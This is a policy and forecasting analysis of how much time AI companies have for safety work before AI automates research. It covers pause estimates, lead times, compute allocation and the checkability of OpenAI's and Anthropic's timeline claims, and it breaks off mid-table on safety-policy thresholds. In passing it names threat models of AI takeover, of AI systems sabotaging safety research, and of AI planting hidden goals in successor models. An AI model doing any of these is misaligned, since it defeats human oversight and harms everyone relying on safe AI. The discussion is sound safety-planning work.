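Since *T* is uncertain, a single window isn't enough. Suppose a forecaster gives the deadline a 25% chance of falling within six months, 50% within twelve and 75% within thirty, with the probability spread evenly in between. A safeguard that needs 11 months, after allowing for lead and delay, has a 54% chance of being ready in time. Finishing it three months sooner raises that chance to 67%. For a safeguard that needs 27 months, the same saving raises the chance only from 29% to 33%. A safety team with several projects therefore gains most by speeding up those that would finish around the time the deadline is most likely to fall.

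### How much lead there is to spend

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the best-known estimates of usable lead. It sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead | 1–3 years |
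| C | A leading AI company, by using its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is otherwise not slowing down | Almost none; the team has limited compute |
| E | Nobody in particular | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The extra time can't explain all of that difference, because a world willing to devote ten years to safety would also use them better. These figures are one researcher's judgments from October 2025. But the table shows how little time a single company can provide, since even the top of Plan C's range is less than a tenth of the time under Plan A.

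The draft roadmap allows a slightly wider range for a company acting alone, one to twelve months. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). So the lead over the nearest rival is probably near the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. A company could use the longer lead over China only if its American rivals slowed down with it.

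The company can't use up its whole lead before it hands research over to AI systems. The roadmap reserves some for afterward, because those systems will need time to proceed carefully while less careful rivals catch up. The company would also lose its lead if someone stole the model. The roadmap makes an odd but sensible exception for the case where Chinese progress comes mostly from stolen American models and methods. Slowing down early would then barely reduce the American lead, because Chinese developers would slow down too.

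### Why calendar time misleads

If AI speeds up capabilities and safety research by different factors, the same nine months will produce different amounts of progress in each. Suppose AI doubles the pace of capabilities research but speeds up safety research only 1.5 times. In nine months, capabilities would advance as much as they used to in 18 months, and safety as much as it used to in 13.5. A safety team that had planned on 18 months of work before capabilities reached that level would have four and a half months of it, or a quarter, left to do.

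If capabilities advance *c* times as fast as before and safety work *s* times as fast, safety work advances by *s*/*c* months at its old pace for every month of old-pace progress in capabilities. The table shows how much safety work gets done while capabilities advance by what used to take 18 months. The three paces span the range that METR said would not surprise it at Anthropic.

| Speed of safety work | Capabilities at 1.3 times the old pace (14 months) | At twice the old pace (9 months) | At three times the old pace (6 months) |
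|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 months' worth | 9 | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 21 | 13.5 | 9 |
| 2 times | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 times | 42 | 27 | 18 |

When the two speeds are equal, the team gets the 18 months it planned for, however soon the date arrives. The harm to safety therefore comes from a gap between the two speeds, not from an early date in itself.

The table assumes that both speeds stay constant, which is optimistic. If progress in capabilities sped up from twice the old pace to four times over the nine months, it would amount to about 27 months' worth at the old pace instead of 18. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if AI research keeps its past returns and nothing else slows it. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. If people needed two months to install a safeguard,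 capabilities would advance by more than a year and a half's worth of today's progress before it was in place.

Some safety work also has a minimum duration. Testing how an agent behaves over a month of continuous work takes a month, unless the agent runs faster, and a training run that needs a committee's approval has to wait until the committee meets.

### How far AI can speed up safety work

The second number in the calculation, *s*, is harder to estimate, but some evidence is encouraging. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems working by themselves have found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. When a safety problem has a clear score, agents can try many methods and keep the ones that work, as they do in mathematics and programming. For such problems, there is no obvious reason for safety work to lag behind capabilities at all.

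Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems can, in some situations, predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Such a prediction is easy to test when the idea is meant to raise a score. But people may not find out whether a method keeps future models honest until those models exist, and until then even experts could be wrong about it. With so few reliable answers to learn from, models may get better at judging which safety problems and methods are worth pursuing more slowly than they improve at tasks with clear answers.

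The work AI can't do limits the overall speed of safety work, just as it does in capability research. If AI did a third of safety work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the field as a whole would go 1.5 times as fast. If AI did two thirds instantly, the field would go three times as fast. The 1.5 in the example corresponds to AI completely taking over the easily scored third of the field, so it is not especially pessimistic.

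People also have to check what the AI produces. The roadmap expects that once AI systems are capable enough to take over research, human understanding will be the bottleneck, so even smarter systems would not produce more usable safety research. The systems might also sabotage the work, which the roadmap ranks as the second most important threat to guard against, after AI systems planting hidden goals in their successors.

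The speed-up probably differs a lot between safeguards. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Researchers can easily check whether an attack on a test system succeeded, but research into whether an AI system is hiding its goals is much harder to score. A forecaster would do better to estimate *s* for each safeguard than to pick one value for the whole field.

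### Compute for safety

A company can also speed up safety work by giving it more compute. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. If it doubled that share to 12%, and if labor and compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, safety research would go about 1.4 times as fast. Capability research would slow by about 3%, because its share of the compute would fall from 94% to 88%.

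In the nine-month example, safety would get 19 months' worth of progress instead of 13.5, and capabilities would get 17.4 instead of 18, which would put safety ahead. If chips matter less for safety research, with a weight of one third, safety would get 17 months' worth, still nearly enough to close the gap. The gain depends on having good enough projects to use the chips on, and it would shrink if the company kept doubling the share. Even so, few pauses could achieve as much while reducing a company's lead so little.

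This makes the split between safety and capabilities work one of the most useful facts for an outsider to know, but no outsider has verified it. METR had planned to verify it, but Anthropic dropped the check. A forecaster who uses Anthropic's figure is trusting the company's own judgment of how much of its work counts as safety.

### What Anthropic's delay buys

Amodei has written two essays in favour of slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in autumn 2026, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, joint control by democratic governments and industry over the pace of AI, and coordination with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined possible legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

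Two of those actions directly affect the time left for safety work. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capability research. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

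The AI Futures Project used its model to study both measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the same model to the waiting periods.

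| Measure | Full automation of AI R&D (SAR) | Nearly all white-collar work (TED-AI) | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later (Lifland) | About 4 weeks later (Lifland) | 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later for 60–90 days (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months later for 60–90 days (Lifland) | 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |

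The training delay has so little effect because research continues. Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum user annawang (2026) uses the term "algorithmic overhang" for the unused improvements that pile up during the delay and all go into the next model.

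A waiting period does more because it slows the feedback loop. Suppose research runs at twice the human pace with the old model and would run at three times with the new one. If the company must wait 60 days to use the new model, it loses 60 days of human-paced progress, which takes 20 days to make up at the new pace. The wait therefore delays the next model by only 20 days, because the old model is nearly as good. If the new model would have raised the pace from two to six, the same wait would delay the next model by 40 days. These delays add up over successive models, so the later milestones in the table move further than the early ones.

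Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI companies to stop altogether, made a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that there would be six generations of models before people lose the ability to intervene, multiplied that by a wait of 14 days for each, and got less than three months. He assumed that no progress happens during the waits, which he called optimistic. Comparing his result with Gould and Bostock's 37 days gives a rough idea of how optimistic that was.

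All the figures in the table come from one model, which gave the acceleration at Anthropic less than a 4% chance three months before METR reported it. The figures are too uncertain for the difference between 37 days and 50 to be meaningful. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. If a company had to wait only after large advances, it could use a series of small ones without waiting. A low estimate for the training delay seems reasonable, though the exact figure may be wrong, because research would be unlikely to stop for six weeks just because one training run had not begun.

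But the estimate answers only one question. If the deadline is the arrival of dangerous research capabilities, Anthropic's delay adds two or three days to the window. If the deadline is the existence of a new model worth stealing, the delay adds the full six weeks, because that model can't exist until Anthropic trains it. Better security was one of the two reasons Amodei gave. For that purpose the delay does what it should, provided Anthropic really does finish the security work by January. (Thieves may of course be quite happy with the models it already has.)

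The waits are also directly useful. Under annawang's version, a company would file a digital fingerprint of a model with an auditor and could then use the model only for safety testing until the wait ended. Even if this hardly moved the date of automation, it would guarantee some days of testing before a model started to influence its successors. She suggests starting with ten days and possibly rising to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only when many agents work together for a long time, take longer to find.

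Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where companies are only months apart, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of two or three days. If the delay barely slows Anthropic's research, it also uses up little of Anthropic's research lead. It may cost Anthropic six weeks of sales of the next model, which is a real sacrifice, but a company can give up revenue without gaining much time. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That move could add more to the safety window than the delay does, because it both lowers *c* and raises *s*.

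### Where OpenAI's compute went

OpenAI's restrictions in July and August provide the only published measurements of what happens inside a company when it slows part of its work. After the July breach, OpenAI shut down the service its agents used to run code during training, then restored it with much tighter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

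The July shutdown affected nearly everyone who trained models this way, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their systems. A narrower restriction followed on 7 August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and required all work on Astra to move to more secure environments. In the following week, compute assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but compute assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI says made up for about 85% of the drop.

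These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in question, and that the total fell by only about 2% because researchers had found other uses for the chips. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with compute freed by new controls.

That doesn't mean research slowed by only 2%. Researchers may learn less from experiments on a weaker model than from experiments on the best one, and OpenAI didn't report what the substitute work achieved. Much of the Astra work before 7 August also tested new safeguards, so the drop was not only in capability research. Still, the July restriction, which covered most of the work, reduced total compute use, while the August restriction, which covered a single model, mostly shifted compute to other work.

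Lifland prefers a cap on all the compute a company uses for AI R&D, for which there is no such easy substitute. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree not to train models beyond certain levels of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. The length of a delay would then depend on progress in safety instead of a preset date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss figures, but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. A company held back by a loss limit could therefore use its chips for reinforcement learning instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought the limit would help, though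 less than other measures, and warned that companies could game it.

### Whether pauses are worth it

Amodei favors slowing AI development, but not stopping it, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He thinks the right choices could make the risk very small, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would help greatly. He rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

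Pachocki's further argument for continuing is that the world needs smarter models to defend itself against other AI systems. Kahn calls this circular, since it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. It isn't entirely circular, because models that find and repair software flaws do make everyone harder to attack. But Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

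The critics mostly accept that pausing has downsides, but object that these pauses are too short. Häggström points out that Anthropic committed to 14 days while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone, and thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, he would have the companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

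The roadmap argues that a company with a limited lead should generally save most of it until its AI systems could take over safety research, because each month of pause would then produce more safety work. A two-month pause now, with safety work going 1.5 times as fast as before, would yield three months' worth of work at the old pace. If AI later made the work five times as fast, the same pause would yield ten months' worth. Waiting gains much less if people remain the bottleneck, and a company that waits has to keep control of more dangerous systems in the meantime. The roadmap also predicts that companies will in practice go past the point at which they should pause.

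Most of this disagreement stems from different estimates of how much safety work remains. If a few months would be enough, a leading company could use its own lead to do the work. If it would take a year or two, the American companies would have to slow down together, which would use up their whole lead over China and probably more. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping, and that is far longer than any American lead. On his view, only an agreement with China could provide enough time. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar view from Kokotajlo, who thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months.

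Nobody has measured how much safety work remains. The evidence is much better for short pauses with a definite purpose. OpenAI needed weeks to install isolation and monitoring that it should have had before July, and Anthropic wants six weeks to secure a model before that model exists. In both cases people already know how to build the safeguard and mainly need time to install it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, harshly criticizes Anthropic's general strategy but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A pause meant to give researchers time to solve problems they don't yet understand has to be far longer than any a company has offered.

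## Testing whether a company's stated date can be checked

An AI company's published date for automated research is of little use to a safety team unless the company also explains what it expects to happen by then, how likely it thinks this is, and how anyone could tell whether it has happened. With those details, a team might reasonably plan around the date, since companies know most about their own progress.

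Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it were more precise and came with predictions for earlier dates that people could check. Without those, outsiders have to wait until the final date to learn whether the company was right, and if it was, they will have lost the time they needed to prepare.

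### A test with seven parts

For a date to be checkable, and useful for safety, the company has to supply seven things:

1. A defined milestone. Two people with the same evidence should agree on whether it has happened.
2. A date. "Early 2027" could end in April or in June, so a month or a day is better.
3. A probability. A miss should embarrass a company that gave an 80% chance much more than one that gave 30%.
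4. Intermediate predictions. These are results the company expects well before the date, preferably ones that people with later dates do not expect.
5. A measure. The company should choose in advance what it will count and what value is a pass.
6. An independent judge. Somebody outside the company needs access to the data and the freedom to publish a disagreement.
7. A consequence for safety work. The company should commit to doing something differently if progress is on schedule or ahead of it.

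The last item has little to do with good forecasting. A company could predict its own progress perfectly and still start every training run before its monitoring was ready.

A checkable statement can be short. Suppose a company announces a 60% chance that by 31 March 2028, its AI systems will complete at least half of a sample of two-week research projects without help. The company also expects them to complete half of a sample of three-day projects by March 2027. An outside evaluator will draw both samples and publish the results. If the systems reach the three-day milestone more than three months early, the company will not start any large training run until the evaluator has tested its monitoring. No AI company has published anything this specific about automated research, but making such a statement would not require new science.

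### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two goals in an October 2025 livestream. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he said OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the core of the company's research program.

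On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". The tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI did not specify how often the system must succeed to meet this definition, how much direction it may need, or what share of research tasks are well defined enough to count. It published evidence on how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed, but that evidence does not supply these criteria. OpenAI also said that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human intervention, but those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. The interventions also don't count against the claim, because the definition allows human direction.

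OpenAI did not state a success rate for its goal, and whether it meets the goal could depend on that rate. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company work implied that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 12 minutes. On the curve that relates success to task length, with *k* at 0.5 as before, such agents would complete about 27% of tasks that take three working days. This is a rough illustration, but at that rate OpenAI could truthfully say that its system "can" carry out such tasks, whereas it would have missed the goal if it had promised a 50% success rate.

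Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. Gear Live thought the figures were probably accurate but complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check them.

Gear Live suggested watching whether better models arrive faster than they used to. That is a good way to tell whether AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't test this goal, since even a reliable intern might have little effect on the pace of new models. OpenAI wrote that overall progress probably would not rise as fast as its usage figures.

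OpenAI's claim is probably true, largely because the definition is easy to meet. By mid-2026, OpenAI's agents were doing multi-hour research tasks with frequent human help. That fact is more useful to a safety team than the claim, and researchers could have learned it from the success rates without the announcement about interns.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

The second goal has kept its date, March 2028, but OpenAI has described it in several ways.

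| When | What OpenAI said it would have by March 2028 | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "A legitimate AI researcher" | How good a researcher, and at which parts of the job |
| June 2026 | Possibly "a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its staff | What fraction, and whether of hours, tasks or results |
| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher; OpenAI's stated aim is one that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision | How much supervision, and how much progress |

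The differences are large. Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025) took the original goal to mean a system that could handle entire research projects autonomously. The June wording comes from Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026), which also says that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) read this as a retreat from fully autonomous research, and left open whether OpenAI's reasons were technical or social.

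A plan that keeps people involved is probably safer, but it is harder to check, because OpenAI could argue that it has already carried it out. In August 2026, agents accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays in its research organisation, or about 76%. If running time is the measure, that is surely "a significant fraction", and OpenAI reached its goal 19 months early. But if the goal is a system that plans and completes whole projects, OpenAI was still far from it and may well miss it, since planning was a minimal part of what its agents produced.

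Kahn describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. This interpretation is sensible, but the wording is Kahn's rather than OpenAI's, and "less" is no easier to measure than "significant". OpenAI could make its 2028 date checkable by adopting an existing test. It could use Cotra's, which is met if dismissing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, or state what share of the tasks on Epoch AI's list it expects AI to lead or do alone.

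### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic made its prediction in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In a blog post about them, it wrote that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission, it wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but it also stated without qualification that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. In the blog post, Anthropic attributed its expectation to an essay by Amodei, who had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

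The essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and it works by itself for hours, days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The description is fairly detailed, but it does not specify which jobs the AI must be able to take over.

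Greenblatt therefore operationalized it, meaning that he restated it precisely enough for observers to agree on whether it had come true. In his version, powerful AI can do three things:

- automate AI R&D fully or almost fully, so that AI systems working alone advance the field at least about as fast as human researchers would;
- do nearly all the remote research work of any given company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
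- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not necessarily all of them at once.

Greenblatt would consider the prediction false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously had none of these three abilities. This test is generous to Anthropic because it stretches "early 2027" to the middle of the year, and a plausible case for just one of the abilities would avoid a clear failure. He thought the first ability would be the easiest to judge, at least for the staff of AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait longer, because the prediction doesn't require Anthropic to release the system.

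### What a miss would prove

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic gave no probability. Some of its language suggested more than 50%, but words such as "could" suggested closer to 25%. He assumed Anthropic meant about 50%.

That missing number determines how much anyone can learn from the result. Suppose an observer starts out trusting Anthropic and Greenblatt equally, and Greenblatt gives powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by the stated date. If Anthropic meant a 50% chance, the observer should put about 65% of their trust in Greenblatt if powerful AI does not arrive by then, and 89% in Anthropic if it does. If Anthropic meant 25%, those figures fall to 56% and 81%, and a miss would teach the observer almost nothing.

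So a single miss would be weak evidence against Anthropic's judgment, as Greenblatt also warned, while a hit would be strong evidence for it. Several intermediate predictions would have given observers more evidence, and sooner.

In March 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt believed the first part had not come true on time. Anthropic's figure for its own code exceeded 90% in September 2026, a year after the deadline. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. When Greenblatt wrote his post, AI probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic kept, but its employees reported a speedup of only 20–40%.

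### The timeline Greenblatt derived

He knew of no predictions from Anthropic about early 2026, so he worked out what the company should expect if its stated date was right. He started with the scenario in *AI 2027* and judged that AI progress in October 2025 was about where the scenario had placed it in June 2025. In the scenario, something like powerful AI arrives 27 months after that point. For it to arrive by March 2027, the same progress would have to happen in 17 months, or roughly 60% of the time.

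The timeline includes a figure for how much AI speeds up research engineers. A speedup of 3 means AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work three times as fast, including in design and meetings. The figure covers only engineering, so it should be higher than the labor uplift for research as a whole, and much higher than overall acceleration.

| Month | Engineering speedup in Greenblatt's timeline | Later estimates of how much faster people worked | Later estimates of overall acceleration |
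|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Engineers: 1.4 at the start of 2026 (Greenblatt) | No separate estimate |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Engineers: 1.6 at the start of April (Greenblatt). Anthropic staff: 4, by their own account | 1.15–1.2 (Greenblatt) |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Researchers: about 2.5 from coding agents alone (Kwa) | No separate estimate |
| September 2026 | 5 | Coding: 2 (Kokotajlo, August). Researchers: roughly 4 to 12 (Kwa's formulas, applied to Anthropic's code output) | 1.9 for the year from October 2025, about 1.7 of it due to AI (METR) |

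Greenblatt's estimates for early 2026, from Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), put reality slightly behind the timeline in the spring. Anthropic's staff survey puts it far ahead, but surveys of this kind are weak evidence. METR (2026) found in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that an earlier staff survey revealed little about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

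The timeline and the evidence agreed more closely by June. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is for the uplift to everything researchers do. Coding agents presumably help more with engineering than with the rest, so his estimate is compatible with an engineering speedup of almost 3. The estimates for September range from 2 to 12, too wide a range to show whether the true figure was 5.

METR's measurement of overall acceleration doesn't rely on anyone's impression of their own speed, but it doesn't settle the question by itself, because we have to convert it into engineering speed to compare it with the timeline. In November 2025, Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. By that estimate, if AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, engineers are about ten times as fast, which is twice the timeline's figure for September.

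But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution was about 1.24, barely above the 1.15–1.2 that Greenblatt had associated with engineers working 1.6 times as fast. METR's range therefore includes both the timeline that leads to powerful AI in March 2027 and Greenblatt's own, much slower forecast, in which engineers would be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. The measurement is still too imprecise to test the intermediate prediction well.

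### Predictions about tasks

The timeline's other predictions are easier to judge. It predicted that by September 2026, AI systems would succeed at most engineering tasks inside the company that would take a person many months, and at 90% of those that would take a few weeks. That did not happen, at least not with any publicly known model. In November, the best public models could finish benchmark tasks that take a person about a work week. Greenblatt thinks the equivalent length for ordinary tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter, or two or three days.

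AI was ahead of the timeline on one kind of work, however. The timeline had AI systems usually completing huge programming projects with easily checked results, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch, by October or November 2026. By April, Greenblatt had seen AI systems do such projects on a scale that would take people months or years. In his own tests, described in a post for Redwood Research, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large projects, though the code was low quality. He had expected the time horizon for such tasks to be about four times as long as the time horizon on METR's benchmark, and now estimated that it was around twenty times as long.

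In the remaining steps, AI would fully automate research engineering in December 2026 and all of AI R&D in February 2027, a month before powerful AI. By Anthropic's own ratings, none of its AI R&D work was fully autonomous in August 2026, so fully automating research engineering by December would have required an extremely rapid change.

Greenblatt's own forecast was also wrong, in the opposite direction. He expected AI to reach a 16-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached it in the spring. A reader commented under his post that Anthropic's "model seems to be on track." It was too early to conclude that, but progress in 2026 was much faster than Greenblatt had expected.

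### How the forecasts have changed

In an April 2026 post, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He did not give a new figure there for powerful AI by early 2027. In August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats every human at every job around 2033.

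In the original post, he said how he would respond to evidence for Anthropic's view. If by June 2026 AI was making research engineers at least three times as fast and usually completing multi-week tasks inside AI companies, he would move his median for full automation to about mid-2029 and raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%. His August median was still 2030 or 2031, which suggests he did not think AI had met those conditions. If he had not stated them in advance, readers could not tell whether he was ignoring the evidence or had judged it insufficient.

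The closest thing to a revision from Anthropic came from its co-founder Jack Clark. In September 2025, he confirmed that the company still held something like the original prediction. In May 2026, he gave only a 30% chance of AI research without human involvement in 2027. Greenblatt's version of powerful AI includes that ability and much more, so Clark's chance of powerful AI by the middle of 2027 must have been well below 30%. But Clark was writing in his own newsletter and did not present this as a correction.

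Since then, many forecasters have moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's report. A reasonable estimate of the chance of powerful AI by July 2027 is now well above 6%, but still below the 50% that Greenblatt took Anthropic's original claim to mean.

A missed date would also be harder to interpret now than in 2025. Anthropic did not say whether its prediction assumed development at full speed, and it has since delayed training its next model. If powerful AI has not arrived by July, Anthropic could attribute the miss to its own caution, even if the delay barely slowed its research.

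### Google DeepMind

In November 2025, Greenblatt knew of no AI company other than Anthropic with an official timeline for AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If he was right, Google DeepMind had no official date to test. Employees also make forecasts, such as Ege Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, but he was giving his own opinion in a debate, so the forecast should not be treated as his company's.

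Google has published some measurements of what its AI systems have achieved, including the length of internal tasks they can do and the computing time AlphaEvolve saved. These measurements don't show how the company expects those systems to progress, so outsiders have little evidence to work from. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI was speeding up Google DeepMind's engineers much less than those at OpenAI or Anthropic. He added that many of DeepMind's engineers might be using Anthropic's models, in which case the speedup could be much larger.

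### The companies' side

When OpenAI's leaders announced the two dates, Pachocki called them "internal goals" and warned that OpenAI might be quite wrong about them. People often set goals they have only a moderate chance of reaching, so it would be unfair to score a missed goal as if it were a confident prediction. But a company can also attach a probability to a goal, which would help a safety team judge how seriously to take the date. A goal also gives staff a reason to reach the milestone on time even if safeguards are late, or to settle for an easy definition of it.

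Methods for measuring how much AI has automated AI research are also new. OpenAI calls its own efforts preliminary, and the independent researchers at METR have had similar trouble with measurement. A company that had committed to one measure in 2025 might now be stuck with a bad one, such as Amodei's share of code written by AI. Companies should still choose measures, but this risk is a good reason to name several and to explain any change publicly.

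Publishing details can also help competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting parts of METR's report, and OpenAI says it has to balance openness against protecting proprietary information. The concern is reasonable for some measures, such as how efficient a company's training has become. But stating a probability or defining the milestone reveals almost nothing technical, and a company can give even sensitive measures to an outside judge who publishes only the result. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this is possible but requires the public to trust the judge.

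A company that names a date invites criticism that it could avoid by staying silent. Critics have scrutinized statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google DeepMind has mostly avoided such criticism. If critics punish every missed date, companies will say less. OpenAI proposes legally requiring leading companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. This would remove the advantage of silence, but the law would still have to specify what companies must measure and who checks it.

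### Scoring the statements

The table includes Greenblatt's version of Anthropic's prediction for comparison. He could supply a definition, a deadline and checkpoints, but as an outsider he could not give others access to Anthropic's data or commit the company to act.

| Part of the test | OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI: AI researcher by March 2028 | Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | Greenblatt's version of Anthropic's prediction |
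|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined milestone | Partly: no success rate or limit on human help | No: the description has changed | Partly: detailed, but unclear about which jobs | Yes |
| Date | Yes | Yes | Partly: the wording varies | Yes: start of July 2027 |
| Probability | No: "plausible" | No: "plausible", later "may" | No: "expect" and "could" | Yes: 6%, against an assumed 50% for Anthropic |
| Intermediate predictions | No | Partly: the intern was a first step | Partly: only Amodei's share of code | Yes: speedups and task lengths through 2026 |
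| Measure | Partly: success rates, but no pass mark | No | No | Partly: nobody measures engineering speedup well |
| Independent judge | No | No | No: METR assessed acceleration, not this prediction | No |
| Consequence for safety work | No | No | No | No |

The bottom row matters most for the safety window. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't safeguard well enough, and it paused some training in the summer of 2026. But it hasn't tied the promise or the pause to its progress toward an automated researcher. Anthropic ties safety requirements to the thresholds in its policy, not to its forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

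## Testing the thresholds that are meant to trigger safeguards

A safety policy can tie safeguards to a condition instead of a date. For example, a company can promise to have them ready by the time AI speeds up its research by a stated amount, rather than by March 2028. The company then doesn't have to forecast the date correctly, but it does have to notice when it reaches the threshold, and if the safeguards aren't ready by then, it has to pause development until they are. Suppose a safeguard takes four months to install and the company starts only at the threshold. If development continued during those four months, capabilities would advance by eight months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, or 20 months' worth at five times the old pace.

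### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025, is the oldest of the three main policies. OpenAI was still using it to rate its models in September 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has been at version 3.1 since April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

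| Threshold | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Protect the model from theft to OpenAI's High security standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
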